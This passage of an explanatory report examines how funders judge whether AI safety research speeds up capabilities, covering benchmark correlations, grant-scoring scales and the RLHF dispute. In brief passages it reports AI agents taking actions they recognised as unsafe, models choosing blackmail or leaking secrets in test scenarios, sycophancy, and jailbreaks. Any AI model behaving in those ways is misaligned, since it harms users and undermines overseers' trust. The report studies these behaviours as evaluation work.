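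- A second paper tests whether AI agents behave morally in text adventure games. To run the experiments, its authors made a widely used software library generate text more efficiently. The sheet admits that this helps capability research, but calls it a minor part of the work and points out that other tools gave similar speed-ups.
- A third paper improves the detection of unusual inputs. This might one day help models choose what to learn from, but the sheet notes little crossover between the two fields so far.

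The argument about the software library is that the fraction q in the formula is low, since other people had already produced much the same gain. That is sensible, and a reviewer could check it by comparing the tools. The first reason is more worrying because, if authors count only what their own paper contains, the induction-heads researchers could have left the box empty, since other people designed H3.

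Hendrycks and Mazeika chose all five papers as examples of work that reduces existential risk. The examples help readers learn to fill in the sheet, but they cannot show whether it would identify a harmful paper. Authors filling in the sheet also have the same incentives as they had when writing NeurIPS impact statements.

### A completed sheet

Hou and Green (2023) filled in the sheet for their own paper, *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*. They argue that AI must fit human values at four levels at once: individuals and families, organisations, nations, and the whole world. In their example, a social media company that earns money from attention may show people increasingly divisive material, which harms its users, their country and sometimes other countries. The paper is a short conceptual essay without experiments.

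The paper's answer to question 9 says that the framework encourages people to consider safety in its wider social setting before they improve capability. It concedes that somebody could use the framework to direct AI towards bad ends more thoroughly, but concludes that the paper "promotes safety more than hindering it". The answer to question 10 says that the framework speeds up AI only in the way that any broad model of society might. It acknowledges that a malicious user could try to set AI systems against each other, but says that such people already know how to sow discord.

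An outside reviewer could check some of these claims.

| Claim in the sheet | What a reviewer could check | What the check could establish |
|---|---|---|
| The paper hardly advances AI capability | Whether it contains a model, code or a training method | The claim is very probably right, since it contains none |
| Malicious people already know how to exploit conflicts between the levels | Documented cases, such as the use of social media against minorities in Myanmar | Some of them do, which suggests a low q |
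| The constructive side of the idea had remained implicit | Earlier work, including an interview in which Max Tegmark discussed "multiscale alignment" | How much of the idea was new, and so roughly how large p is |
| The framework will help developers build safer AI | Later projects that used it | Nothing at the time of publication |

Hou and Green mention the Tegmark interview and say they cannot tell exactly how similar the two frameworks are. Their openness is helpful because a reviewer can start there.

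Their verdict is probably correct, because if a is almost zero, N is positive as long as the paper does any good. But the same would be true of almost any harmless essay, and the sheet has no question about the size of the effect. Question 4 comes closest, since authors describe a future in which the research prevents a large loss of life, but they do not have to estimate how likely that future is or how much the paper would contribute to it. A funder with a limited budget would need both estimates.

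Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend that experimental papers report both how much a method improves a safety score and how much it changes a standard measure of capability, such as accuracy in recognising images. This would give reviewers more evidence. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at noticing unusual pictures, so a new method should do better than its accuracy would predict. The paper on misleading pictures passes easily, because its method makes classifiers harder to fool while making them less accurate on ordinary images and more expensive to train.

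### Building a general capability score

*Safetywashing* (the title is a play on "greenwashing") extends this comparison to entire benchmarks. Its central measurement is the correlation between a model's general capability and its score on a safety benchmark. The calculation has five steps:

1. Test a set of models on many capability benchmarks, such as mathematics, general knowledge and common sense.
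2. Rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise a test with widely spread marks would dominate.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. Use it to give each model a single capability score.
4. Test the same models on a safety benchmark, and arrange its scores so that higher means safer.
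5. Rank the models by capability and by safety, and calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.

If no two models tie, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 when the rankings match exactly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The next table is an invented example with four models and only two capability tests. With two tests that tend to rise together, the first component weights them equally, so the capability score is the sum of the rescaled results divided by √2.

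| Invented model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 40 | 30 | −1.82 | 55 | 80 |
| X | 50 | 50 | −0.32 | 60 | 90 |
| Y | 60 | 45 | 0.10 | 58 | 60 |
| Z | 70 | 75 | 2.04 | 80 | 70 |

The models rank in almost the same order on truthfulness as on capability. Only X and Y swap places, so ρ is 0.8. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. On resistance to jailbreaks, every model is two places away from its capability rank, so Σd² is 16 and ρ is −0.6. In this example, the more capable models tend to be easier to jailbreak.

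### The correlations

*Safetywashing* based its main results on the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in these scores, so one number describes a model's general capability fairly well. The average correlation between the benchmarks was about 0.68, and the paper treats anything under 0.40 as low.

| What the safety benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
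|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting one kind of automated jailbreak | TAP | −0.43 |
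| Avoiding ethical violations in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.53 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with general capability, so a developer could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety.

Models seem to become better at recognising right and wrong as they grow, without necessarily behaving better. Scores on ETHICS, which mainly tests knowledge, correlate with capability in the opposite direction from scores on the sycophancy and text-game benchmarks, which test behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks for AI systems that act on a user's behalf, also covers several studies in which agents recognised an action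 as unsafe and took it anyway. Some of the reviewed studies found that more capable models were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave unprompted.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. In simplified form it is the average of

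(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first term concerns calibration. If one model is right 95 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and each always states its own accuracy as its confidence, both are perfectly calibrated. But their Brier scores are about 0.05 and 0.24, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. In *Safetywashing*, the accuracy of language models had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score and 0.20 with a measure that keeps only the calibration term.

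### What the correlations imply about a research project

A high correlation suggests that a safety property will improve anyway as companies train larger models, so research on that property has a low p in the formula. Suppose a project yields three months of safety progress, nine tenths of which would have come from larger models. If the project does not speed up capability, N is 0.1 × 3, or +0.3, which means the project has done no harm but has achieved little for its cost.

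The correlations don't measure an individual paper's effect, because they compare finished models and not the research behind them. A paper that makes a particular model more truthful without making it more capable is still a safety improvement, even though truthfulness and capability usually rise together. A paper on jailbreaks could have a large capability externality if it also introduced a cheaper way to train models. To measure a paper's effect, a reviewer would have to test the same model with and without the new method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. *Safetywashing* warns that researchers have often ignored this kind of rule once a benchmark became popular.

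The negative correlations may be the most useful to a funder. If larger models are more sycophantic, ordinary progress will not solve the problem and may make it worse, so research on sycophancy probably has a higher p. *Safetywashing* sometimes calls these correlations "low", which hides the difference between a property that capability does not affect and one that it worsens. The figure for biological weapons is a separate case because it is nearly true by definition. The benchmark counts dangerous knowledge as unsafe, and more capable models know more.

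The method also covers only what researchers already know how to measure. *Safetywashing* left out transparency because the field had no well-established benchmark, so it provides no figure for work like the induction-heads project. The paper's evidence shows that popular alignment benchmarks fail to isolate the dangers theorists describe. That is not enough to support its broader conclusion that alignment theory, which reasons from possible future dangers to present research problems, is a counterproductive guide for safety research. A theorist could accept the evidence and ask for better benchmarks.

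Still, *Safetywashing* warns funders that applicants have a reason to describe capability research as safety research when safety is what gets funded. A funder could ask applicants to report how closely their chosen safety measure correlates with capability, and to explain what their method would add to safety at a fixed level of capability.

### Later tests of the correlations

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. They found the same general pattern as *Safetywashing*. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to each other, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship with capability was strongly negative. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other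 bias benchmarks. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

The study also raises a problem for anyone seeking a benchmark that measures safety alone. Different benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, because the differences could arise from distinct parts of a concept such as bias. But sharing a format was a better predictor of agreement between benchmarks than sharing a concept. A benchmark can therefore have a low correlation with capability because its scores reflect its own design.

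*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. On one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five real models. Models' scores on that measure had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless had a correlation of only 0.16 with the same test.

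The results also depended heavily on the number of models tested. With seven models, scores for spotting harmless records on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with scores for refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, so the two appeared to conflict. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

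Statistical theory predicts that kind of instability. Two unrelated rankings of seven models will often have a correlation of 0.5 by chance, and occasionally one near 0.8. With 26 models, the number in *Safetywashing*, chance can produce a correlation of almost 0.4. The paper's correlations of 0.8 or more are therefore too large to attribute to chance, but the smaller ones could easily be noise, including some of the negative ones for jailbreaks. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because models from the same company resemble each other.

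The correlations can also change as new models appear. Wang and colleagues measured how often models chose blackmail or leaked secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour. Among 40 models the correlation was −0.16, although the difference could be due to chance. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 in the larger group, whereas *Safetywashing* had found negative correlations with different models and attacks. A funder who used such figures to judge which problems making models larger would solve on its own would have to keep updating them.

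In the same data, models with similar capability differed in safety depending on which company made them. The study cannot show why, and it included only a few models from each company. But the result suggests that safety depends on developers' choices as well as scale, so safety research could make a difference.

### Sorting papers with language models

A funder with thousands of proposals might hope to automate some of this work. Language models can already sort large numbers of papers by subject. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used one to place 69,290 papers in four classes: ethics, reliability and explanation, general machine learning, and safety. The model put 3,172 of them (4.6 per cent) in the safety class. The researchers told it to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, so that a second, more careful stage could remove the mistakes. They also had people label a set of papers for validation,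 and they plan to release that set.

| Project | Papers | What the labels describe | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whose Safety?* | 69,290 | Main focus: ethics, reliability, general machine learning or safety | A set of papers labelled by people |
| *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) | 31,505 | Which abilities of language models a paper studies | Two experts reviewed 50 papers |
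| *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) | 6,442 | Safety, ethics or a mixture, from keywords and a language-model filter | A confidence score and written reasoning from the model |
| *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) | 144 | Topics such as fairness, privacy, truthfulness and safety | Agreement with human labels of 0.79 and 0.72 for two models |

The agreement figures in the last row are values of Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They are far higher than the figure for individual reviewers in the simulated NIH panels, but they may be too high. When a model disagreed with the human annotator in *From Interpretability to Control*, the annotator looked at the model's suggestion and sometimes changed the human label to match. If the researchers calculated kappa after that step, it overstates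 how much the two would have agreed independently.

Small validation samples are another weakness. If a model correctly labelled 40 of 50 randomly chosen papers, its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 69 and 91 per cent. That precision may be enough to describe trends across a field, but not to decide whether one team gets a grant.

More importantly, all four projects label papers by topic, not by effect. The scheme in *Whose Safety?* would probably put the induction-heads paper under reliability and explanation, and H3 under general machine learning. Both labels would be reasonable, but a funder couldn't tell from them that the induction-heads paper had helped the designers of H3. A funder who counted every paper with a safety label as positive would also reward the relabelling that *Safetywashing* warns about.

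Model results on the TASTE proposals suggest that judging effects is much harder for a model than sorting by topic. A sensible trial would give several models and experts the same papers from, say, 2020, with all later information removed. Each would independently fill in questions 9 to 14 of the X-Risk Sheet. The organisers could measure agreement on each box, then check whether papers with ticked boxes had more influence on later capability research.

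Such a trial would have to use models whose training data excluded the later research, or they would repeat the outcome from that data instead of predicting it. The trial could also test only predictions about how a paper contributed to new capabilities, because citations and acknowledgements leave some record of that, while there is no comparable record of the accidents the paper prevented.

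## AI safety funders that screen for faster AI progress

Funders of AI safety research have more reason than most to ask whether a grant would also speed up AI, and a few have published rules relevant to this. A US government programme excluded some proposals from the start, and two small charitable funds have used a scoring scale that includes negative scores.

### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

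In February 2023, NSF invited proposals for research on the safety of systems that contain machine learning. Its partners were Good Ventures, a charitable foundation, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The planned budget was $20 million over two financial years. NSF's call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), excluded proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on standard tasks.

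Suppose one team wants to train a more accurate image classifier and expects self-driving cars that use it to crash less often. NSF would have excluded this proposal because the cars would become safer only by getting better at driving. A proposal to build a monitor that detects when the classifier is unreliable and slows the car down would have been in scope, even if the classifier became no more accurate.

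The rule guards against the problem that *Safetywashing* later measured, where researchers take credit for safety gains that more capable models would have brought anyway. In the formula *N* = *p*·*s* − *q*·*a*, such a project has a low *p*. But the rule does not limit *a*, so a team with a real safety method could speed up AI a great deal and still be in scope.

The induction-heads project would probably have qualified, because NSF wanted new methods for interpreting "the internal logic of learned models" and for improving a system's performance by adapting that logic directly. The hypothetical university team's cheaper training method would have been out of scope, but only because the project does not focus on safety.

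Reviewers applied NSF's two usual criteria, including Broader Impacts, and four more that were specific to the programme:

- whether the proposal describes the system's machine learning components and explains why they suit it;
- whether it gives a plain-language rationale for its safety plan, and explains why the safety properties matter;
- whether it states the conditions under which the system should be safe, and offers techniques for checking how far it is;
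- whether it has a rigorous plan for validating those techniques, by simulation, prototypes and tests on actual systems.

These are good questions for judging whether a safety claim is sound, but none are about speeding up AI. NSF could reject a proposal as out of scope, but its reviewers had no criterion for weighing side effects on AI capabilities against a safety gain. The two charitable partners could see the proposals and anonymized reviews, but NSF alone made the decisions.

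Readers on an AI safety forum disagreed about how much the rule excluded. One took it to mean that research that would also do a lot to advance AI capabilities was explicitly out of scope. Another replied that it excluded only work that makes a system safer by making it more competent on standard metrics. On that reading, a team could still propose to improve a model's situational awareness (its grasp of what it is and its circumstances), or to develop insights that would help capability researchers more than safety researchers. The second reading fits the wording better, because the rule concerns how a project increases safety, not its other effects.

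NSF announced awards of $10.9 million to 11 projects in the programme's first year, or about $1 million each. Many of the projects concern machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton team planned to develop a supervisory system that monitors robots and self-driving cars and intervenes when necessary, and a University of Virginia team planned to search for rare situations in which a vehicle's software fails. Two projects, one led from Harvard and one from UCLA, deal with generative AI.

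Few of these projects look likely to speed up general AI research, but some might lead to earlier product releases. The University of Wisconsin–Madison team wants to detect data unlike what a system normally receives. This is work on out-of-distribution robustness, and Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether progress in that area makes released products safer. NSF's reviewers could approve the project without taking a position on that question.

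The programme's second and last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

### A scale that runs below zero

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) began in December 2023 as an offshoot of the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small grants to individuals and new projects. It supports technical safety research, policy work and the training of new researchers. At its launch, the fund warned that bad grants can be "actively harmful" (AI Risk Mitigation Fund, 2023). It was particularly concerned about work that might contribute to significantly faster AI progress, which could leave less time to develop protective measures. It also worried about work that developers could use to make dangerous AI look safe.

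The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes how its managers act on these concerns. One manager assesses an application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. The others may then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score exceeds a threshold, "likely set to between 2.5 and 3". Other reviewers then check approved applications for matters such as compliance with charity law, and almost all pass.

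The scale lets a reviewer rate a harmful project below a useless one, which the REF and NSF's criteria do not. But the average rating can hide disagreement about whether a project's impact is positive or negative. The table shows two invented applications, each rated by three reviewers.

| | Disputed project | Agreed project |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | +5, +4, −1 | +3, +3, +2 |
| Average | 2.67 | 2.67 |
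| Median | +4 | +3 |
| Lowest score | −1 | +2 |
| Standard deviation | 2.6 | 0.5 |

The fund would approve both projects at a threshold of 2.5 and refuse both at 3, even though all three reviewers of the agreed project think it would do some good and one reviewer of the disputed project thinks the world would be better off without it. Using the median would make this worse, because it would remove the dissenter's influence and rank the disputed project higher.

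### What a negative score means in practice

The Long-Term Future Fund used the same scale. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* gives the fund's threshold as 2.9 in August 2023, after it had varied between 2.0 and 2.5. The fund said that, however much money it raised, it would never support a project it expected to do more harm than good.

Its scores were precise only near the threshold, because managers mainly wanted to know whether an application would clear it. Averages of −1 and +1 both led to refusal, so managers had little reason to distinguish carefully between them. This was a sensible way to save time, but it makes the scores weak evidence about whether a refused project was harmful or just not good enough.

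Managers also used the negative half of the scale in different ways. A score of zero was supposed to mean that a grant was no better than burning the money, and a negative score that the manager expected harm. One manager wrote in the comments that they usually gave a low positive score when they weakly suspected harm, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave negative scores but offered to change or delete them if colleagues felt strongly.

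Such habits could decide whether the disputed project is funded. If the third reviewer weakly suspects harm but writes +1 instead of −1, the average rises from 2.67 to 3.33 without any change in the reviewer's opinion of the project. An average of 3.33 clears any threshold in the ARM Fund's range.

Many applications had too few scores for anyone to notice a disagreement. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), one manager said that two or three people usually rated each application, while another, Oliver Habryka, said that a single manager evaluated the vast majority of grants and the fund's chair then checked the decision. A third added that more people tended to score applications that were close to the threshold or had more potential for both benefit and harm, where extra opinions are most useful.

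When several managers did score an application, they often disagreed about how to weigh its possible benefits against its possible harms. They also disagreed about work intended to slow AI down. One manager was keen to fund projects that would buy time for safety research, but Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, the fund's parent organisation, was "pretty unsure of the sign" of such work. Parikh was concerned about overhangs, in which computing power keeps accumulating during a pause and AI might then advance very quickly when the pause ends.

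### Keeping disagreement visible

The easiest remedy is to report the spread of the scores along with the average. A standard deviation of 2.6 would prompt the managers to discuss the disputed project before funding it. But scores can vary widely without anyone fearing harm. Scores of +5, +2 and +1 also average 2.67 and have a standard deviation of 1.7, although every reviewer thinks the project is worth something. Flagging any score below zero would be more precise, but it would miss the suspicions that some managers record as low positive scores.

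Funders could avoid this by separately asking each reviewer to estimate the probability that a project does more harm than good. A reviewer could then support a project while admitting to a 30 per cent chance that it is harmful. Honest estimates might be uncomfortably high. One Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker doubted that any attempt to improve the long-term future could have much more than a 60 or 70 per cent chance of being good on balance.

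Another option is to let any reviewer veto a grant, which would stop the disputed project but would also stop good projects that one person had misjudged. Suppose that of 100 applications, 90 are good and ten are harmful. Each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one and a 50 per cent chance of recognising a harmful one, and the reviewers judge independently. The chance that at least one of k reviewers objects to a good project is

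1 − 0.9<sup>k</sup>

With three reviewers this is 27 per cent, so the veto would block about 24 good projects and about nine of the ten harmful ones. The veto is better than funding everything only if the average harmful project does nearly three times as much damage as the average good project does good. With five reviewers, the veto would block 41 per cent of the good projects.

On a small panel, a single reviewer already has something like a veto. With three reviewers and a threshold of 2.5, one −3 is enough to block an application that the other two score +5, because the average is only 2.33. With five reviewers, even a −5 can't block an application that the other four score +5, because the average is still 3. A dissenter's power therefore depends on how many colleagues score the application and on how willing the dissenter is to give extreme scores. The manager who offered to delete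 negative scores did so partly to avoid distorting the result. The Long-Term Future Fund briefly tried weighted voting, which might have helped, but abandoned it.

None of these remedies works well if reviewers influence each other before they score. At the ARM Fund, the other managers read the first manager's assessment before giving their own scores, so +3, +3 and +2 may all partly reflect the first manager's opinion. The fund could ask the other managers to score the application before reading the assessment. This would take more of their time, because they could no longer rely on the first manager's summary, and most work on the fund only part-time.

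### Other funders in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million, far more than either of the small funds had available. It listed 21 research areas and marked some as favourites, and Open Philanthropy said a few others would face a high bar. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, and those with strong submissions then wrote a fuller proposal. The main page of the call does not set a separate test for whether a project would speed up AI progress.

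Open Philanthropy instead did much of its screening when it chose the topics. The advantage is that a funder can think carefully about 21 areas but not about hundreds of applications. EPSRC's delegates suggested something similar when they proposed assessing whole programmes for harm. The weakness is that projects within an area can differ a great deal. One area was training models that are weak when they answer immediately but much stronger when they reason at length in ordinary language. Such models could be safer because people can read the reasoning. But a method that greatly improved a model's reasoning would also interest capability researchers, so a funder would still need to look at the individual proposal.

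Government funders face the same tension. Open Philanthropy's call pointed applicants to several schemes run by the UK's AI Security Institute, including a bounty programme for new evaluations and "agent scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Testers need good scaffolding to find the most dangerous things a model could do, but a company could use the same software to build a more capable product. The institute could reasonably argue that q is low, because companies already develop their own scaffolding.

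Some funders have focus areas that could speed up AI progress. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) lists four priority areas, one of which is automating research and forecasting. A tool that automates safety research might automate capability research just as well, and there are more capability researchers than safety researchers.

The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, has funded narrower work. Its December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes grants for projects chosen from more than 100 proposals. Several of the projects measure whether AI systems can help with cyberattacks or carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* is to spend its remaining money on similarly narrow projects. Measuring a dangerous ability probably adds less to general capability than a new training method does,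 although a developer can also use a test as a target for improvement.

### After the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with a seed grant of about $1 million and a new full-time team. EA Funds says the new fund will concentrate on technical safety and governance, and promises quarterly reports with an assessment of impact. The launch announcement does not mention screening applications for whether the work would speed up AI progress, though the team may still consider this.

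The new fund expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. This approach, often called hits-based giving, comes from venture capital, where an investor can lose no more than the money invested. The ARM Fund also accepts it, but points out that a grant can do worse than nothing. Suppose that one grant in twenty is worth +100 and the others are worth zero, so the average is +5. If three of the others actually did harm worth −40 each, the average would be −1. A funder that counted those three as zero would think its strategy was working.

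Some of the old fund's managers planned to continue making grants through the ARM Fund and a new platform called Lightcone Commons. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that evaluators on the platform rank projects by priority, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. The ARM Fund was due to take part in the first round as a funder, and the round was expected to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. It is unclear whether the ARM Fund still scores its own applications from −5 to +5.

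Because this arrangement doesn't average evaluators' conflicting judgments, a donor who fears faster AI progress can follow evaluators who share that fear, and another donor can follow someone else. However, a ranking doesn't show whether a project is worth funding at all. The lowest-ranked project could be useless or dangerous, and donors couldn't tell unless the evaluator can also mark it as one that nobody should fund. If one donor follows optimistic evaluators, the disputed project may still get its money, which is the problem Sandberg saw in having many independent funders.

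### Refusals, regrets and accuracy

The Long-Term Future Fund wrote more openly about its decisions than most funders, but it does not seem to have identified any grant that it refused or regretted for speeding up AI. Other funders may have had such cases without announcing them. *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes applications that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly accepted or rejected, but fictionalises them to protect the applicants. In 2023 somebody asked the fund's managers which past grants they disagreed with. One answered that the fund had supported too many biology projects. Parikh replied that criticising particular applications might look like "punching down" and could make people wary of applying.

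There may also have been few such cases. A grantmaker who had recently assessed many of the fund's AI safety applications argued in 2023 that safety research rarely speeds up AI by accident. The grantmaker attributed the overwhelming majority of capability advances made in the name of AI safety to people who were trying to improve capability, as with GPT-3. If so, a funder could identify most of the projects that speed up AI by looking at their aims. That would not have identified the induction-heads research, which was not meant to produce a better model. But designs like H3 had limited effect at the time, so the example does not show that accidental effects are usually large.

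Refusing a grant may not stop the work. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linch (2023) warned that other funders sometimes have a good reason for turning down a well-known project. Many of the projects in the post later received money from other grantmakers or private donors. A rejected applicant might also do something worse instead. Linch asked people the fund had turned down not to work on capabilities at a leading AI company, while acknowledging that reasonable people disagree about whether such work is harmful. A refusal that sent a researcher to such a company could speed up AI more than the grant would have.

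There is no published evidence on how accurately these funds predict whether a project will do good or harm. In *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, the managers said they had no formal process for making such forecasts. One had found that a useful set of forecasts took at least five to ten hours to write, which would be hard to justify for a small grant. A quicker alternative was to predict whether a trusted outsider would still be excited about the grant a year later. This would test how well managers predict the outsider's opinion, which is easier to measure than harm but might be as mistaken as the managers' first impression.

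Outside reviews do not fill the gap. A review of some of the fund's early grants put the success rate at 30 to 40 per cent, but a project can meet its own goals and still speed up AI. The charity evaluator Giving What We Can (GWWC) examined the fund in 2023 with limited access to information, partly because the fund was not set up for that kind of evaluation. GWWC had hoped to examine it again, according to *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*. Linch wrote in 2023 that funders in this field should carefully evaluate their past grants but were not competent enough to do so.

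One manager had suggested revisiting the grants whose scores had differed most, to see whether the fund should require consensus or back anything that one person was excited about. This would also be a practical way to study disagreements about whether a grant would do good or harm. A researcher could take the grants that received both high and negative scores and check whether capability researchers later used the results. The sample would leave out projects that dissenters had stopped, and it would miss some cases where a manager suspected harm but gave a low positive score. The fund does not appear to have published such a study before it closed.

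## The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good test of whether funders can judge afterwards if AI research did good or harm, even if they cannot tell from a proposal. Safety researchers did much of the early work on this training method, which helped turn language models into popular products. Several of the people involved have explained their reasoning in public, but they still disagree about whether the work was good on balance.

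### How RLHF works

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue a piece of text. Given a question, such a model may simply produce more questions, because questions often come in lists. Developers use RLHF to turn it into an assistant, usually in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model produces several answers to each of many new requests, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people will prefer.
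3. The language model answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the usual version of step 2, the reward model treats the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−d</sup>)

where d is A's score minus B's. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent.

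People judge only a sample of answers and the reward model does the rest, which makes the method affordable. But the reward model copies human opinion imperfectly, and the language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. In step 3, developers therefore usually maximise

r − β log(π / π₀)

where r is the answer's score, π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave after step 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the earlier model would almost never have produced needs a very high score to be worth giving.

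### From a safety project to a chatbot

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on the method at OpenAI. The simplest plausible way to make an AI system do what people want is to have people rate its actions and train it to act in ways they rate highly. Christiano expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people cannot always judge an action's consequences and a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop obeying. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements cost too much for the approach to work at all, so they took little interest in its deeper problems. He hoped a working version would get people started on fixing these problems.

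The first experiments taught simple behaviours to agents in toy environments. A team started by Geoffrey Irving then applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to make InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later.

*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) traces how safety researchers contributed to the chatbots of all three leading companies. Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, reports that ChatGPT inherited much of its code from WebGPT, a project that several researchers had joined for safety reasons. Irving moved to DeepMind and led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF that later contributed to Gemini. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which presented its first assistant as a laboratory for alignment.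 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had doubted that RLHF would work but concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

### Christiano's assessment

Christiano still thought in 2023 that the early work had been worth doing. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of three and a half years is about four days. He called them wild guesses, and placed himself among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but outside the top ten.

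The estimate is low partly because Christiano thought RLHF had added little to companies' profits so far. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became more valuable. Safety researchers are also a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so any progress they cause as a side effect should normally be a small part of the total. He compared avoiding RLHF to slow AI down with opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public turns against new ones.

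Most of the benefits Christiano claimed for RLHF were for later research. Debate, one of the more ambitious proposals for supervising AI, has AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and it needs much of the same machinery. Building a basic method also shows which predicted failures happen. Christiano did not defend all RLHF research on these grounds, and wanted researchers to show that each new project would help with an important failure.

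### How much ChatGPT sped up AI

Oliver Habryka, the Long-Term Future Fund manager, objected in the comments that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano at first found that figure unreasonable. Once it was clear that Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, Christiano was probably happy to accept it.

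| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's effect due to RLHF | Small, since imitation would have done nearly as well | At least half |

Habryka's estimate was higher because he thought the new money would go more directly towards powerful AI than most investment does, and because he gave some weight to the possibility of a much more intense race. Multiplying his figures gives at least four to eight weeks of acceleration from RLHF itself. If a month of safety progress is worth a month of delay, as the simple model of net effect assumes, RLHF would have had to produce at least one to two months of safety progress to offset that acceleration. On Christiano's figures, a few days or weeks would be enough. Neither of them estimated the safety progress in months, so even if one of them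 is right about the acceleration, it remains unclear whether RLHF's net effect was positive or negative.

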